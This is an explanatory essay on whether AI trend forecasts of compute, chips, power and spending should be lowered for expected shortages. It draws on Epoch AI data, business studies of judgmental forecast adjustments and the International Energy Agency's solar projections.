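# Adjusting AI Trend Forecasts for Limits on Power, Chips, Data and Capital

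## Trend lines for AI and the adjustments forecasters make to them

Many forecasts of artificial intelligence (AI) begin with a trend line. A forecaster takes past measurements of a quantity, such as the number of arithmetic operations developers use to train their largest models, fits a line to them and extends it into future years. The forecaster often then lowers the line because shortages of electric power, chips, training data or money may keep the quantity from growing that fast.

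The second step, lowering the trend line to allow for shortages, seems reasonable because nothing grows fivefold a year forever. But forecasters can misjudge when growth will slow, and a forecast lowered too early can be less accurate than an unadjusted one. The question is whether forecasts adjusted for shortages have so far been more accurate than plain extrapolation. The answer may differ for AI's inputs and its abilities. Developers may find ways to get more ability out of the same computing power, chips and electricity, so a forecast could be right about chips and wrong about what the systems can do.

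### Straight lines on a logarithmic scale

Suppose a quantity starts at 1 and grows fivefold a year, reaching 5 after one year, 25 after two and 125 after three. On an ordinary graph, those points form a curve that soon looks vertical. On a logarithmic scale, where each equal step upward multiplies the value by ten, they form a straight line, because the logarithm rises by the same amount every year (log₁₀ 5, or about 0.7). This growth is exponential, and statisticians call the fitted line log-linear.

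A quantity that grows fivefold a year gains 0.7 orders of magnitude (factors of ten) a year, or 2.1 in three years. It doubles every 12 months × (log 2 ÷ log 5), or about 5.2 months. The computing used to train frontier language models has grown at this rate since 2020, according to *Trends in AI*, a dashboard kept by the research organisation Epoch AI.

Small differences in growth rate compound. A quantity that starts at 1 and grows fivefold a year reaches 125 after three years, about twice the 64 it would reach at fourfold a year. After six years the figures are 15,625 and 4,096, a ratio of nearly four.

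A footnote in Epoch AI's *AI in 2030*, a 2025 study that Google DeepMind commissioned, gives the usual reason for expecting a straight trend line on a logarithmic scale. Exponential growth arises when a quantity grows in proportion to its current size, as investment and chip performance often have. That is a reason to try a straight line first, but it doesn't ensure that the slope will hold.

Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, model the costs of 53 technologies with exponential trends. If p is the cost and μ the yearly rate of change, then p(t) = p(0)·e^(μt), and the logarithm y = log p follows the line y(t) = y(0) + μt. Real data scatter around this line. One approach treats each year's deviation as temporary, so the series keeps returning to the line. Farmer and Lafond prefer a random walk with drift, y(t) = y(t−1) + μ + n(t), in which each year's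 shock n permanently shifts the series. The forecast for τ years ahead then adds μτ to the latest observed value of y.

The choice affects how much confidence a forecast deserves. If the yearly shocks are independent with standard deviation K, their sum over τ years has standard deviation K√τ, and any error in the estimated slope adds a further error proportional to τ. A trend forecast should therefore come with a range that widens with each year ahead. Farmer and Lafond warn that single-figure forecasts can be dangerous when the uncertainty is large and people take them too seriously.

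### The quantities that forecasters extrapolate

The most familiar series is training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model. Another is chip sales, which analysts count in H100-equivalents because chips differ in performance. One H100-equivalent is the computing capacity of one Nvidia H100 chip. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer*, from January 2026, put the cumulative world total at more than 15 million H100-equivalents and estimated that those chips would draw over 10 gigawatts of electricity, excluding the overheads of servers and buildings. The power figure is calculated from the chip count, so the two figures are not independent evidence.

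Data series on AI spending track either the cost of one training run or a company's total computing bill. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* page lists Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure as nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023.

Capability is harder to plot as a trend line. One approach pools results from many tests into a single index. According to Epoch AI, the top score on its Epoch Capabilities Index has risen by 14 points a year since the first "reasoning" models appeared in September 2024, and this trend is a straight line on an ordinary, non-logarithmic scale. The other approach is the time horizon, developed by the evaluation organisation METR. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR estimates how long a human expert needs for each of more than a hundred software tasks, fits a curve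 relating an AI agent's chance of success to that time, and finds the task length at which the chance is 50% (or 80%). A two-hour time horizon therefore describes the difficulty of the tasks, not how long the agent works. METR warned in May 2026 that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks, which will make some forecasts hard to score.

The table puts five series on a common scale. The time-horizon rate covers 2019 to 2025 and appears in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025). Epoch AI expected the power rate to hold to 2030.

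| Series | Unit | Growth per year | Doubling time | Orders of magnitude per year | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute, frontier language models | FLOP | 5× | 5.2 months | 0.70 | Epoch AI |
| Cost of training | Dollars | 3.5× | 6.6 months | 0.54 | Epoch AI |
| 50% time horizon | Human working time | 3.3× | 7 months | 0.52 | Whitfill and colleagues |
| Computing power of chips sold each quarter | H100-equivalents | 2.5× | 9 months | 0.40 | Epoch AI |
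| Power demand of frontier AI | Gigawatts | 2.1× | 11 months | 0.32 | Epoch AI |

### Baselines, adjustments and limits

A baseline forecast is what a statistical method produces from past data alone, before anyone changes it. The simplest baseline for AI is pure extrapolation, which continues a fitted trend, usually a straight line on a logarithmic scale, with no change for expected limits. A judgmental adjustment is a change a person makes to the baseline because of something they believe the data do not show. The glossary entry IBF's *Judgmental Adjustment*, from the Institute of Business Forecasting, gives the example of a product recall, which changes a competitor's sales outlook and could not have appeared in the sales history. The forecasting textbook chapter OTexts' *Judgmental adjustments* advises against changing a baseline simply because the forecaster thinks the software has misread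 the past pattern.

Even a simple extrapolation depends on which data it includes. In a May 2024 analysis, Epoch AI estimated that frontier training compute had grown 4.2-fold a year since about 2018. That estimate excluded AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero, two game-playing systems whose training used unusually large amounts of compute. Including them lowered the best fit for recent growth to 3.3-fold a year. Over six years, the two rates lead to forecasts that differ by a factor of about four, before any adjustment for shortages.

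A limit is a shortage or ceiling in power, chips, data or capital that could stop a trend from continuing. A limit is binding when it holds a quantity below where it would otherwise have gone. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used only 20–30% of the world's AI computing power in 2025. World chip production was finite, but each company's computing power could still grow faster than production if the company took a larger share. Epoch AI pointed out in a May 2026 newsletter that the companies will have less room to do this as their shares rise, and that their growth would then depend much more directly on total production.

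In 2025 Epoch AI estimated that a single frontier training run used about 2.5% of installed AI computing capacity, that training compute was growing four- to fivefold a year, and that capacity was growing 2.3-fold a year. By rough arithmetic, if runs did not get longer, one run would need every leading AI chip in the world within about five to seven years. The two trends therefore cannot both continue indefinitely, and a forecaster who extends each separately will eventually make contradictory forecasts.

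It is also hard to tell whether a limit is binding, because nobody can observe how the quantity would have changed without it. Buyers may queue for chips and pay high prices while the trend in training compute continues unchanged.

### Ceilings, delays and prices

Limits affect trend lines in different ways, and some are physical ceilings. Epoch AI's *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?* (August 2024) estimates a ceiling set by the speed of light. Data centres that train a model together must exchange updates after every batch of training data, and signals in optical fibre travel at about two-thirds of light speed. A trip around an 11,000-kilometre loop linking US sites takes about 55 milliseconds, and each exchange needs two trips. A 300-day run therefore allows about 240 million exchanges. With 60 million tokens (word fragments) in each batch, the largest efficient run would use roughly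 6 × 10³¹ FLOP, about 300 times the 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP that the trend implied for 2030.

More money cannot make signals travel faster, so signal speed puts a ceiling on training. Even this ceiling rests on a guess, because larger batches would raise it and Epoch AI was unsure how large they can get before training suffers. The stock of human-written text sets a similar but softer ceiling. The stock grows slowly, but developers may be able to get around the limit by using images, video or AI-generated text.

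Construction delays work differently because they are temporary. According to the same study, a US transmission line takes about ten years to complete, new power plants had recently waited an average of five years for a grid connection, and transformers could take up to two years to arrive. Gas and solar plants take less than two years to build. A company that ordered everything early might notice no shortage, while one that decided late could wait years even if it had the money. A forecaster who adjusts for a delay has to estimate both when it will start to slow growth and when it will end. If construction catches up, the quantity being forecast may return to its earlier trend line.

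Epoch AI calculated that paying for new gas-fired power for H100 chips would add about 20% to developers' hardware costs, and that the cost of power might reach 40% of the cost of the chips by 2030. On those figures, expensive electricity would not stop the trend, but the total bill might. A training run of the size expected for 2030 called for a cluster costing hundreds of billions of dollars, and Epoch AI left open whether investors would pay for it. A shortage that makes chips or power expensive also leads to extra production, substitution and saving, together known as a supply response. A forecaster who measures only today's capacity will miss it.

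A single input can face more than one of these limits. In the 2024 study, power was affordable but slow to connect, so its main limit was delay. A forecaster who treated it as a ceiling would have drawn a flat line, when a dip below the trend or no change to it was more likely.

### How to score two forecasts against each other

The natural measure of error for quantities that grow this fast is log₁₀(forecast ÷ outcome). A perfect forecast scores 0, one that is ten times too high scores +1, and one that is ten times too low scores −1. In percentage terms, the last two errors would be 900% and 90%, even though both forecasts are off by a factor of ten.

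In a 2024 analysis, Epoch AI extended trend lines from GPT-3, the OpenAI language model of May 2020, to the release of GPT-4 in March 2023. GPT-3 took about 3 × 10²³ FLOP to train, and Epoch AI put GPT-4's training compute at 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Fourfold yearly growth gave 1 × 10²⁵ FLOP for GPT-4, an error of −0.3 orders of magnitude, and fivefold growth gave 3 × 10²⁵, an error of about +0.2.

Those errors are small, but the growth rates came from data that included GPT-4. Using only models from before mid-2020, Epoch AI found growth of 3.2-fold a year for notable models overall and 6.9-fold a year for frontier models. Those rates imply roughly 8 × 10²⁴ and 7 × 10²⁵ FLOP for March 2023, with errors of −0.4 and +0.5 orders of magnitude. A forecaster in 2020 would have had this wider range and could not have known that the actual figure would fall near the middle.

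Forecasters need to record the sign of the error as well as its size. Adjustments for limits nearly always lower a forecast, so if the adjusted figures keep coming out too low, forecasters have been overrating the limits. An adjustment in the right direction can still make a forecast worse if it is too large. SmartData Collective, a business-analytics site, gives the example of a statistical forecast of 100 that is adjusted to 110 when the outcome is 101. The same can happen with downward adjustments. Suppose the trend line implies 125-fold growth over three years, a forecaster expecting a power shortage cuts that to 20-fold, and actual growth is 100-fold. Growth did fall short of the trend, but the adjustment changed the error from +0.1 to −0.7 orders of magnitude.

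When a forecaster gives a range, the score should also reflect whether the outcome fell inside it. Over many forecasts, 80% ranges should contain the outcome about 80% of the time. One success means little if the range was very wide. For example, Epoch AI's estimate of the training run that available data would allow by 2030 ranged from 6 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³² FLOP, about three and a half orders of magnitude, so only a very surprising outcome would fall outside it.

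Some forecasts, especially of capability, predict the date of a milestone, so their error is measured in months or years. The slope of the trend can be used to convert between errors in time and errors in quantity. If a quantity grows fivefold a year, a forecast that is 0.7 orders of magnitude too high is equivalent to one that is a year too early.

Forecasters can tell whether an adjustment helped only if they also keep the unadjusted forecast. Fildes, Goodwin and De Baets, in *Forecast value added in demand planning*, use the term "forecast value added" for the accuracy that people gain by modifying statistical forecasts, and calculating it requires both versions. A blog post from IBF (2014) gives a hypothetical example of a company whose forecast passes through four stages, with average percentage errors of 40%, 38%, 39% and finally 42% after executives change it. If the company kept only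 the last version, it could not tell that the executives had made the forecast worse.

Both forecasts must also date from the same time. A trend line fitted in 2026 uses two more years of data than an adjusted forecast from 2024, and if it proves more accurate, the extra data may be the whole reason. Fixing the baseline in advance also prevents anyone from later choosing a slope that suits their argument, for example by including or excluding AlphaGo. If a forecaster published only the lowered figure, a fair comparison requires rebuilding the trend line from data that existed when the forecast was published.

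Whitfill and colleagues give two dates for when AI agents will complete month-long tasks with 50% reliability. Their simple extrapolation gives 2029, while their forecast with slower growth in computing gives 2033. Forecasters will be able to tell which is more accurate if someone can measure a month-long time horizon by then.

### Three views of the trend line

Forecasters handle limits in three main ways. The first is to leave the trend line alone unless there is an obvious reason why recent growth cannot continue, as Epoch AI did in its forecasts to 2030. The second is to estimate the likely supply of each input and lower the line only where it crosses one of those limits. Epoch AI's 2024 study used this method and found that power and chips were the tightest constraints, and that fourfold yearly growth could continue within them until 2030. The third is to build the limit into a model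 from the start. Whitfill and colleagues do this by assuming that if growth in computing halves, growth in the time horizon halves as well.

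## When expert adjustments improve a statistical forecast and when they harm it

All three ways of handling limits depend on someone's judgement about which shortages matter and how much. Few such judgements about AI have been tested against outcomes yet. Business and economics offer far more evidence, because many companies keep both the statistical forecast and their staff's adjusted figure, and actual sales are known within weeks. Researchers have used these records to compare many thousands of adjusted forecasts with the statistical forecasts they replaced.

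### Four companies and 60,000 forecasts

The best-known evidence comes from *Effective forecasting and judgmental adjustments* (Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues, 2009), which uses more than 60,000 forecasts and outcomes from four companies based in Britain: a drug company, a food company, a maker of cleaning products and a retailer. At each company, software used past sales to forecast every product's sales for the next period. Planners then considered promotions, weather, stock levels and other news, and changed the forecasts they disagreed with.

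In three of the four companies, planners' adjustments improved accuracy on average. Larger adjustments tended to improve accuracy more, while small ones often reduced it. Downward adjustments were much more likely to help than upward ones, and planners were wrong about the direction more often when they raised a forecast.

*Producing more efficient demand forecasts* (Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues, 2006), an earlier working paper on the same companies, gives the results in more detail. The retailer's planners left most forecasts alone, so only about 12,500 of the 60,000 were adjusted. The table shows errors as a percentage of actual sales, before and after the planners' changes.

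| Company | Direction of change | Average error before | Average error after | Median error before | Median error after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three manufacturers | Down | 46.9% | 26.6% | 20.7% | 15.7% |
| Three manufacturers | Up | 29.1% | 39.6% | 20.2% | 17.6% |
| Retailer | Down | 40.9% | 28.5% | 25.0% | 20.9% |
| Retailer | Up | 32.1% | 64.9% | 21.2% | 43.2% |

When the manufacturers' planners raised a forecast, the median error fell slightly, but the average error rose by ten percentage points because a few very bad changes outweighed many mildly useful ones. However, *Measuring forecasting accuracy* (Davydenko and Fildes, 2013) reports that the published article found upward changes made no significant difference to the average error.

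In *Good and Bad Judgment in Forecasting*, written for general readers, Fildes and Goodwin (2007) put the manufacturers' net gain at 3.6 percentage points and calculated that a ban on upward changes would have raised it to more than 20. The working paper's figures suggest that the larger figure covers only the forecasts that planners lowered. Averaged over every forecast the manufacturers' planners changed, the gain would have been about nine points, still well over twice the actual gain.

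Size mattered partly because larger changes were more often in the right direction. At the manufacturers, 74% of the larger upward changes were in the right direction, compared with 55% of the smaller ones. For downward changes, the figures were 79% and 63%. Fildes and Goodwin's explanation is that senior managers will notice if a large change goes wrong, so planners tend to make one only when they have good information. Planners made many of the small changes to show they were doing their job, or to hedge because they did not trust their own information.

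Fildes and Goodwin attribute the poor record of upward adjustments to optimism. Planners overrated the effect of promotions and price cuts, and colleagues in sales and marketing encouraged them. Before the manufacturers' planners raised a forecast, it was typically about 10% too low, and afterwards it was about 9% too high. They had correctly identified products that would sell better than the software had forecast, but raised the forecasts too much. Their downward adjustments were more accurate, taking forecasts from 14% too high to 2% too low.

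The retailer's results have a different explanation. Its planners would raise a forecast of 500 units to 550 to avoid running out of stock, and still call it a forecast. The 550 was a decision about how much stock to hold, so comparing it with actual sales makes the planners look like worse forecasters than they were. This confusion is common. *Service-level anchoring in demand forecasting* (Fahimnia, Tan and Tahirov, 2024) describes earlier experiments in which people let stock targets influence their forecasts even when told to estimate the most likely demand and rewarded for accuracy. Forecasts of electricity demand for AI may have a similar problem, because a utility that must avoid blackouts has reason to plan for more demand than it expects.

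### How far the results generalise

Fifteen years later, Fildes, Goodwin and De Baets pooled a larger set of about 147,000 forecasts from six studies in *Forecast value added in demand planning*. Adjustments typically improved accuracy for only just over half of products. Downward adjustments again did better, especially large ones. But there was only weak evidence that planners had made good use of information the software lacked, and they seemed to respond to irrelevant or uninformative cues.

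The average is near one half, but results differ widely between companies. Fahimnia and colleagues report that improvements in forecast value added ranged from 16.5% to 84.4% across the datasets. *Measuring the Accuracy of Judgmental Adjustments to SKU-level Demand Forecasts* (Davydenko, Fildes and Trapero Arenas, 2010) reports that adjustments at one consumer goods maker cut the baseline's absolute error by about 10% on average.

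At the drug company Organon, by contrast, expert adjustments made forecasts less accurate on average. Its head office sent model forecasts to local experts, who could change them as they liked. *Experts' adjustment to model-based SKU-level forecasts* (Franses and Legerstee, 2010) compared the two sets across 37 countries and found that the experts' versions were less accurate on average at every horizon from one to twelve months. The experts' bonuses depended partly on their six-month forecasts. At that horizon they gave their own views the most weight relative to the model, and by one of the two error measures their forecasts compared worst with the model's at around six or seven months.

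Part of the variation comes from the quality of the baseline. When the British retailer's planners lowered a forecast, they cut its average error from 40.9% to 28.5%. The original forecast was poor, however, since simply assuming that next week's sales would equal this week's gave an error of 24.5% on the same products. The manufacturers' lowered forecasts were much more accurate than this no-change method, with an average error of 26.6% against 41.4%.

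Forecasters should compare an adjusted AI forecast with a sensible trend line, because almost any adjustment can look useful next to an extrapolation that nobody would have defended at the time.

### Information the baseline lacks

In 1954, the psychologist Paul Meehl gave the standard case for overruling a formula. Suppose a formula predicts that a professor will almost certainly go to the cinema tonight, because he goes every week. Someone who knows that the professor broke his leg this morning should ignore the prediction. The formula may be excellent on ordinary evenings, but its data don't include the broken leg, and the effect of the injury is obvious.

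Economists who run large models of the national economy usually alter the output by hand before they publish it. In 1990 McNees, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Boston, obtained the forecasts before and after adjustment from four prominent American forecasters. Of 841 forecasts for one quarter ahead, 62% were more accurate after the adjustment.

Adjustments helped most where forecasters had fresh information. The models ran on quarterly data, but forecasters could look up current interest rates, and their adjustments improved 90% of the forecasts of short-term rates. Adjustments improved only 36% of the forecasts of imports, for which no accurate current data existed. One exception to this pattern was corporate profits, where adjustments improved the forecasts even though companies report profits late.

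Such information is less useful for forecasts further ahead. When McNees averaged across the four forecasters, adjustment reduced the typical error for 18 of 21 economic variables at one quarter ahead, 14 at four quarters and 11 at eight. By this measure, the forecasters' adjustments did little better than chance at two years. The evidence for longer horizons is thin, with only four to six overlapping forecasts per variable at eight quarters. Two of the four forecasters also did as well at long range as at short range.

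Findings from business studies differ on how the forecast horizon affects expert adjustments. At Organon, the experts did the least damage at the longest horizons. Van den Broeke, De Baets and colleagues (2019), in *Judgmental forecast adjustments over different time horizons*, examined more than 307,200 adjustments in eight business cases and found that both early adjustments and those made close to the sale could reduce accuracy. As the sale approached, planners made more adjustments, which also became larger and more positive.

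### Patterns in noise, double counting and overconfidence

Planners who change a forecast have often only found a story to fit a random movement, though most believe they have information the software lacks. Fildes and Goodwin give an example from December 2003, when the price of US government bonds rose after the capture of Saddam Hussein and fell half an hour later. Bloomberg News used the capture to explain both movements. In the companies Fildes and Goodwin observed, managers closely studied the latest turn in each sales graph and often ignored older data.

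Feedback does not reliably stop people from making harmful adjustments. In a laboratory experiment described in the working paper by Fildes and colleagues, people kept making them even while a display showed that they were reducing accuracy and costing them money. Franses and Legerstee (2009), in *Properties of expert adjustments of model-based SKU-level forecasts*, found that experts' adjustments were largely predictable, and that an expert's earlier adjustment had about three times the weight of the model's past errors in predicting the next one. Adjustments made in response to news should be hard to predict, so this suggests that many experts were adjusting from habit.

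A forecaster can also adjust for a real effect that the statistical forecast already includes. If a shop runs a promotion every December, last December's sales already include its effect, so a planner who raises this December's forecast for the promotion counts it twice. Planners in the four British companies did not separate their sources of information or estimate the effect of each, which, according to the working paper, was a cause of both double counting and omission.

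The same mistake is easy to make with AI trend lines. If chips were scarce in the years used to fit the line, the slope already includes the effect of that scarcity. Only a worse shortage, relative to what developers need, would justify a lower line.

Then there is the weight that forecasters give their own views. McNees measured it with a simple ratio:

J = (published forecast − model forecast) ÷ (actual outcome − model forecast)

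J is the change the forecaster made divided by the change that would have produced a perfect forecast. If J is 1, the adjustment was exactly right. Between 0 and 1, it was too small but still improved the forecast. Between 1 and 2, it overshot but brought the forecast closer to the outcome. Above 2, it overshot so far that the forecast became less accurate than the model's original, and below 0, it went in the wrong direction.

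For one-quarter-ahead forecasts, the ideal weight on the forecaster's adjustment was between 0 and 1 in 46% of cases, between 1 and 2 in 17%, above 2 in 11% and negative in 26%. More than half of the adjustments were therefore too aggressive, although most still helped. McNees also estimated the fixed weight that each forecaster should have given to their adjustments for each variable. Of the estimates that differed noticeably from the full weight of 1, 32 were below it and 13 were above.

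The ratio also works for AI forecasts if the three quantities are logarithms. In the earlier example, a forecaster cut a trend line from 125-fold to 20-fold growth, and the outcome was 100-fold. The cut lowered the forecast by 0.80 orders of magnitude when 0.10 would have been right, so J is about 8. The lowered forecast would have been more accurate than the trend line only if growth had been below 50-fold, the geometric mean of 125 and 20. Anyone who publishes an adjusted forecast can calculate this threshold in advance.

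### Remedies that researchers have tested

If people overrate their own adjustments, one remedy is to average the model's forecast and the expert's. Blattberg and Hoch (1990), in *Database Models and Managerial Intuition*, tested such combinations in five business forecasting situations. The combination always beat both the model and the manager. On average it raised R², the share of variation in outcomes that a forecast accounts for, by 0.09 over the better of the two, an improvement of 16%. They also assessed weighting the two forecasts equally.

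The geometric mean, which is the midpoint on a logarithmic scale, suits a quantity that grows exponentially. If the trend line gives 125-fold growth and the lowered forecast is 20-fold, their equally weighted average is √(125 × 20), or 50-fold. The table gives the errors in orders of magnitude for three possible outcomes.

| Actual growth | Trend line (125-fold) | Lowered forecast (20-fold) | Equal average (50-fold) |
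|---|---|---|---|
| 100-fold | +0.10 | −0.70 | −0.30 |
| 40-fold | +0.49 | −0.30 | +0.10 |
| 20-fold | +0.80 | 0 | +0.40 |

The average is the best of the three forecasts only when growth falls between about 32-fold and 79-fold, but it is never the worst. If the three outcomes in the table were equally likely, its average error would be 0.27 orders of magnitude, compared with 0.33 for the lowered forecast and 0.46 for the trend line. It is a sensible choice for someone who cannot tell which of the other two forecasts to trust more.

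Averaging works best when the expert and the model are independent, so that their errors partly cancel. Planners in the four British companies had seen the software's figure before they changed it, so averaging the two forecasts only halved each change. On data set aside for testing, this reduced the manufacturers' average error after upward changes from 42.5% to 38.1%. After downward changes, it raised the error from 29.8% to 49.3% because it undid half of a good correction.

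The working paper also estimated the best weight to put on the planners' changes. For the manufacturers it was 0.45 for upward changes, or about half, and 0.99 for downward ones, which meant leaving them about as they were. At the retailer the best weights were 0.27 and 0.62. In the pooled study, a bias-correction procedure also improved the adjusted forecasts. Such corrections need a long record of past adjustments, which hardly any AI forecaster has.

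Fildes and Goodwin advise planners to avoid small changes because they take time and may reduce accuracy. But when the researchers tested this advice, cancelling the smallest half of the changes increased the manufacturers' average error from 42.5% to 45.1% for upward changes and from 29.8% to 36.0% for downward ones. Small downward changes were often in the right direction, and small upward changes were not the main problem.

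There is less evidence for making forecasters write down their reasons. The working paper cites earlier research by Goodwin for the idea that requiring an explanation would discourage poorly informed changes. It would also let forecasters learn which kinds of reason turn out to be good. In a survey by Fildes and Goodwin, 69% of companies said they recorded reasons, but none of the four companies they observed did so effectively. Three had software with a place for notes, but planners could not use their notes to explain past changes.

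### Whether the findings transfer to AI

Lowering an AI trend forecast because of a power shortage is a large downward adjustment made for a specific reason. Adjustments of this type have the best record in the business studies. This gives some support for adjusting AI forecasts, but how much depends on why those adjustments did well.

The manufacturers' planners lowered forecasts by 22% on average, whereas cutting a forecast from 125-fold to 20-fold removes 84% of the predicted quantity. According to Fildes and Goodwin, large changes did well because planners feared the consequences of a bold mistake. An AI forecaster who predicts a slowdown several years ahead has less reason for such fear, since readers may have forgotten the forecast by the time the outcome is known. Higher stakes don't guarantee better judgement either, as Organon's experts showed when they gave their own views the most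 weight at the horizon that affected their pay.

Downward changes may have done better only because the planners were optimists. An optimistic planner who still lowers a forecast has probably seen strong evidence. If this explanation is right, a change is more informative when it goes against the forecaster's bias, whether it raises or lowers the forecast.

Some of the advantage also came from measuring errors as percentages. Davydenko and Fildes warn that percentage errors can favour methods that produce low forecasts, and they recommend ratio-based measures that treat forecasts that are too high and too low equally. Upward changes were also larger, averaging 58% at the manufacturers. When planners moved a forecast in the wrong direction, upward changes added an average of 44 percentage points to the error and downward changes added 11.

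Counting how often planners adjusted in the right direction avoids this problem, because the count doesn't depend on the error measure. At the manufacturers, downward changes were right more often than upward ones, but only by 5 percentage points among the larger changes and 8 among the smaller. On a logarithmic scale, which suits AI forecasts, downward changes would probably have a smaller advantage than in the headline figures.

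Whether optimism plays the same part in AI forecasting depends on the forecaster. A chip company's sales chief who lowers a growth forecast is in much the same position as the planners, so the change deserves attention. An outside commentator who has expected a slowdown for years does not have to overcome optimism to predict one again. The working paper also reviews laboratory studies which found that people who extend a trend by eye tend to flatten it, and the case for leaving the trend line alone relies on this habit. If AI forecasters share it, they are inclined to lower the line, as sales planners were inclined to raise forecasts, and the studies would then be a reason for extra care with downward changes.

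Planners at the companies sometimes adjusted a forecast against the latest movement in sales, which is a closer parallel to lowering a steep AI trend line to account for limits. Those adjustments made little difference to accuracy, while adjustments in the same direction as the latest movement reduced the median error by 6 percentage points after a rise in sales and 12 after a fall. The parallel is still loose, because the researchers compared only the two most recent periods and AI trend lines cover years.

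Fildes and colleagues found little evidence that planners who moved a forecast in the wrong direction had merely been a period early. If they had been, their next change should have been right more often than average, but 33% of the manufacturers' changes in the following period were also in the wrong direction, close to the overall rate of 32%. Forecasters often offer a similar defence when a predicted shortage fails to appear, saying they were right about the shortage and wrong about the date.

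Those planners learned how their forecasts had turned out every month, and the study covered 1,536 products. AI forecasters may wait years for a result and have only a handful of series, which are not independent. Training compute, chip sales, power demand and spending all depend on decisions by the same few companies, so a single surprise in investment can make all four forecasts wrong at once. For the same reason, a good record on all four may reflect only one correct judgment about investment.

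Forecasters have a general reason to lower AI trend forecasts that planners lacked for sales forecasts. The sales baselines that planners left alone had almost no typical bias, whereas an exponential trend in chips or electricity must eventually run too high. But that has been true in every year of the AI boom, including those in which growth continued. To improve a three-year forecast, a forecaster needs to know when the trend will start to run too high.

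In Meehl's example, the forecaster has good reason to override the formula because the leg is already broken and the film is tonight. A power shortage can come close to this over short periods. If a training cluster planned for next year needs a grid connection that nobody has begun to build, and its owner cannot generate power on site or move the work elsewhere, the forecaster has information that the trend line lacks. But suppliers can add gas and solar plants well within five years, so today's shortage is a much weaker guide to the power available by then. A forecaster who lowers the trend line that far ahead must also predict how suppliers and developers will respond to the shortage, and that prediction can be wrong as easily as the trend line can.

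## The case for leaving the trend line alone

Forecasters who leave the trend line alone accept that shortages will occur, but they doubt that anyone can predict how much a given shortage will slow growth once suppliers and engineers have responded to it. They argue that a long trend already includes the effect of many past shortages, and that shortages raise prices, which attracts new supply. They also argue that a forecaster can foresee an obstacle but not the solutions others have yet to find, and that people who judge exponential growth by intuition tend to underestimate it, so they are likely to lower a trend line too much.

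### Past shortages are part of the slope

Suppose output of some product doubles every year, except that every fifth year a shortage stops growth completely. Over ten years output grows 256-fold, which averages a factor of 1.74 a year. Extending that average for five more years gives 16-fold growth, which is exactly right if one of those years brings another shortage. A forecaster who correctly predicts the shortage and its date, and subtracts a year's growth from the trend, gets 9.2-fold growth, which is 0.24 orders of magnitude too low. This counts the shortage twice, because the average already includes the effect of a shortage every five years.

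If growth stopped in two of the next five years, output would grow only eightfold, and the lowered forecast would be better. The trend in training compute goes back to 2010, so it includes the worldwide chip shortage that began in 2020. But for most of that time, AI developers were too small to strain an electricity grid, so the slope is weak evidence of how a grid shortage would affect them.

Solar panels show how prices can help end a shortage. Polysilicon, the purified silicon in most panels, became scarce in 2021, and the news site Quartz reported that solar prices had started to rise after years of decline. The energy researcher Ajay Gambhir told the site that prices might hit floors on their way down. But new polysilicon plants were already on the way, and the trade publication PV Tech expected significant quantities from them in early 2022. The world installed about 135 gigawatts of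 solar panels in 2020 and more than 600 in 2025.

In Farmer and Lafond's random-walk model, growth lost in a bad year is never made up. But if high prices attract enough extra supply, the quantity can return to its old trend line, as solar installations did for a time.

### Solar power and the International Energy Agency

The International Energy Agency (IEA) publishes scenarios for solar power in its yearly *World Energy Outlook*. Koomey's *A quick investigation of solar PV projections* discusses a well-known graph of these scenarios by the researcher Auke Hoekstra. In edition after edition, the agency's central scenario started from the latest yearly installations and stayed roughly level. Installations then rose, so the next edition's scenario started higher and again stayed level. According to pv magazine's *IEA versus the reality of solar PV* (2018), the 2018 edition showed the world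 installing just 90 GW a year by 2035, less than the 97 GW it had installed in 2017.

The IEA had considered plain extrapolation. *Is exponential growth of solar PV the obvious conclusion?*, a commentary that followed its 2018 outlook, noted that the solar market had grown 27% a year over five years. At that rate, yearly installations would pass 200 GW in 2020 and 2,100 GW in 2030.

They gave several reasons to doubt it. The world would have to add more than six times as much capacity in a year as it had added across all power technologies in 2015. Governments' ambitions in the US, the EU, Japan, China and India totaled only about 70 GW a year. Solar panels all produce at midday, so their power becomes less valuable as their share of the grid rises. And yearly wind installations had fallen from 65 GW in 2015 to 44 GW in 2017 despite falling costs.

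The table compares the 27% trend with a flat line at 100 GW, which is close to the agency's central scenario. PV Tech reported the 2020 outcome. The later figures are the IEA's, as reported by Øvrebø (2026) in *Kina-brems gir fall i ny solkraft*, and those for 2026 and 2030 are the agency's latest forecasts. Errors are in orders of magnitude.

| Year | 27% trend | Level line | Outcome or latest forecast | Error of trend | Error of level line |
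|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 199 GW | 100 GW | 135 GW | +0.17 | −0.13 |
| 2025 | 656 GW | 100 GW | 634 GW | +0.01 | −0.80 |
| 2026 | 834 GW | 100 GW | 547 GW (forecast) | +0.18 | −0.74 |
| 2030 | 2,169 GW | 100 GW | 632 GW (forecast) | +0.54 | −0.80 |

After three years the level line was slightly more accurate. After eight years the trend line was almost exactly right, and the level line was too low by a factor of six. Counts for 2025 range from 605 GW in pv magazine's *The world added 605 GW of new PV capacity in 2025* (2026) to 698 GW in IEA PVPS's *Fact Sheet* (2026), but the trend line's error is below 0.04 with any of them. The agency's own analysts chose the 27% rate, so critics could not have picked it with hindsight.

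The agency has a partial defence, because its central scenario shows what would happen if governments kept and renewed their existing policies, and doesn't predict that they would do no more. Koomey doubts that this explains the flat projections. If policy had driven the past growth, keeping the same policies should have kept growth going. Panel costs have also fallen 20–25% with each doubling of cumulative production, so two decades of installing 100 GW a year would have made panels much cheaper and more attractive to buyers.

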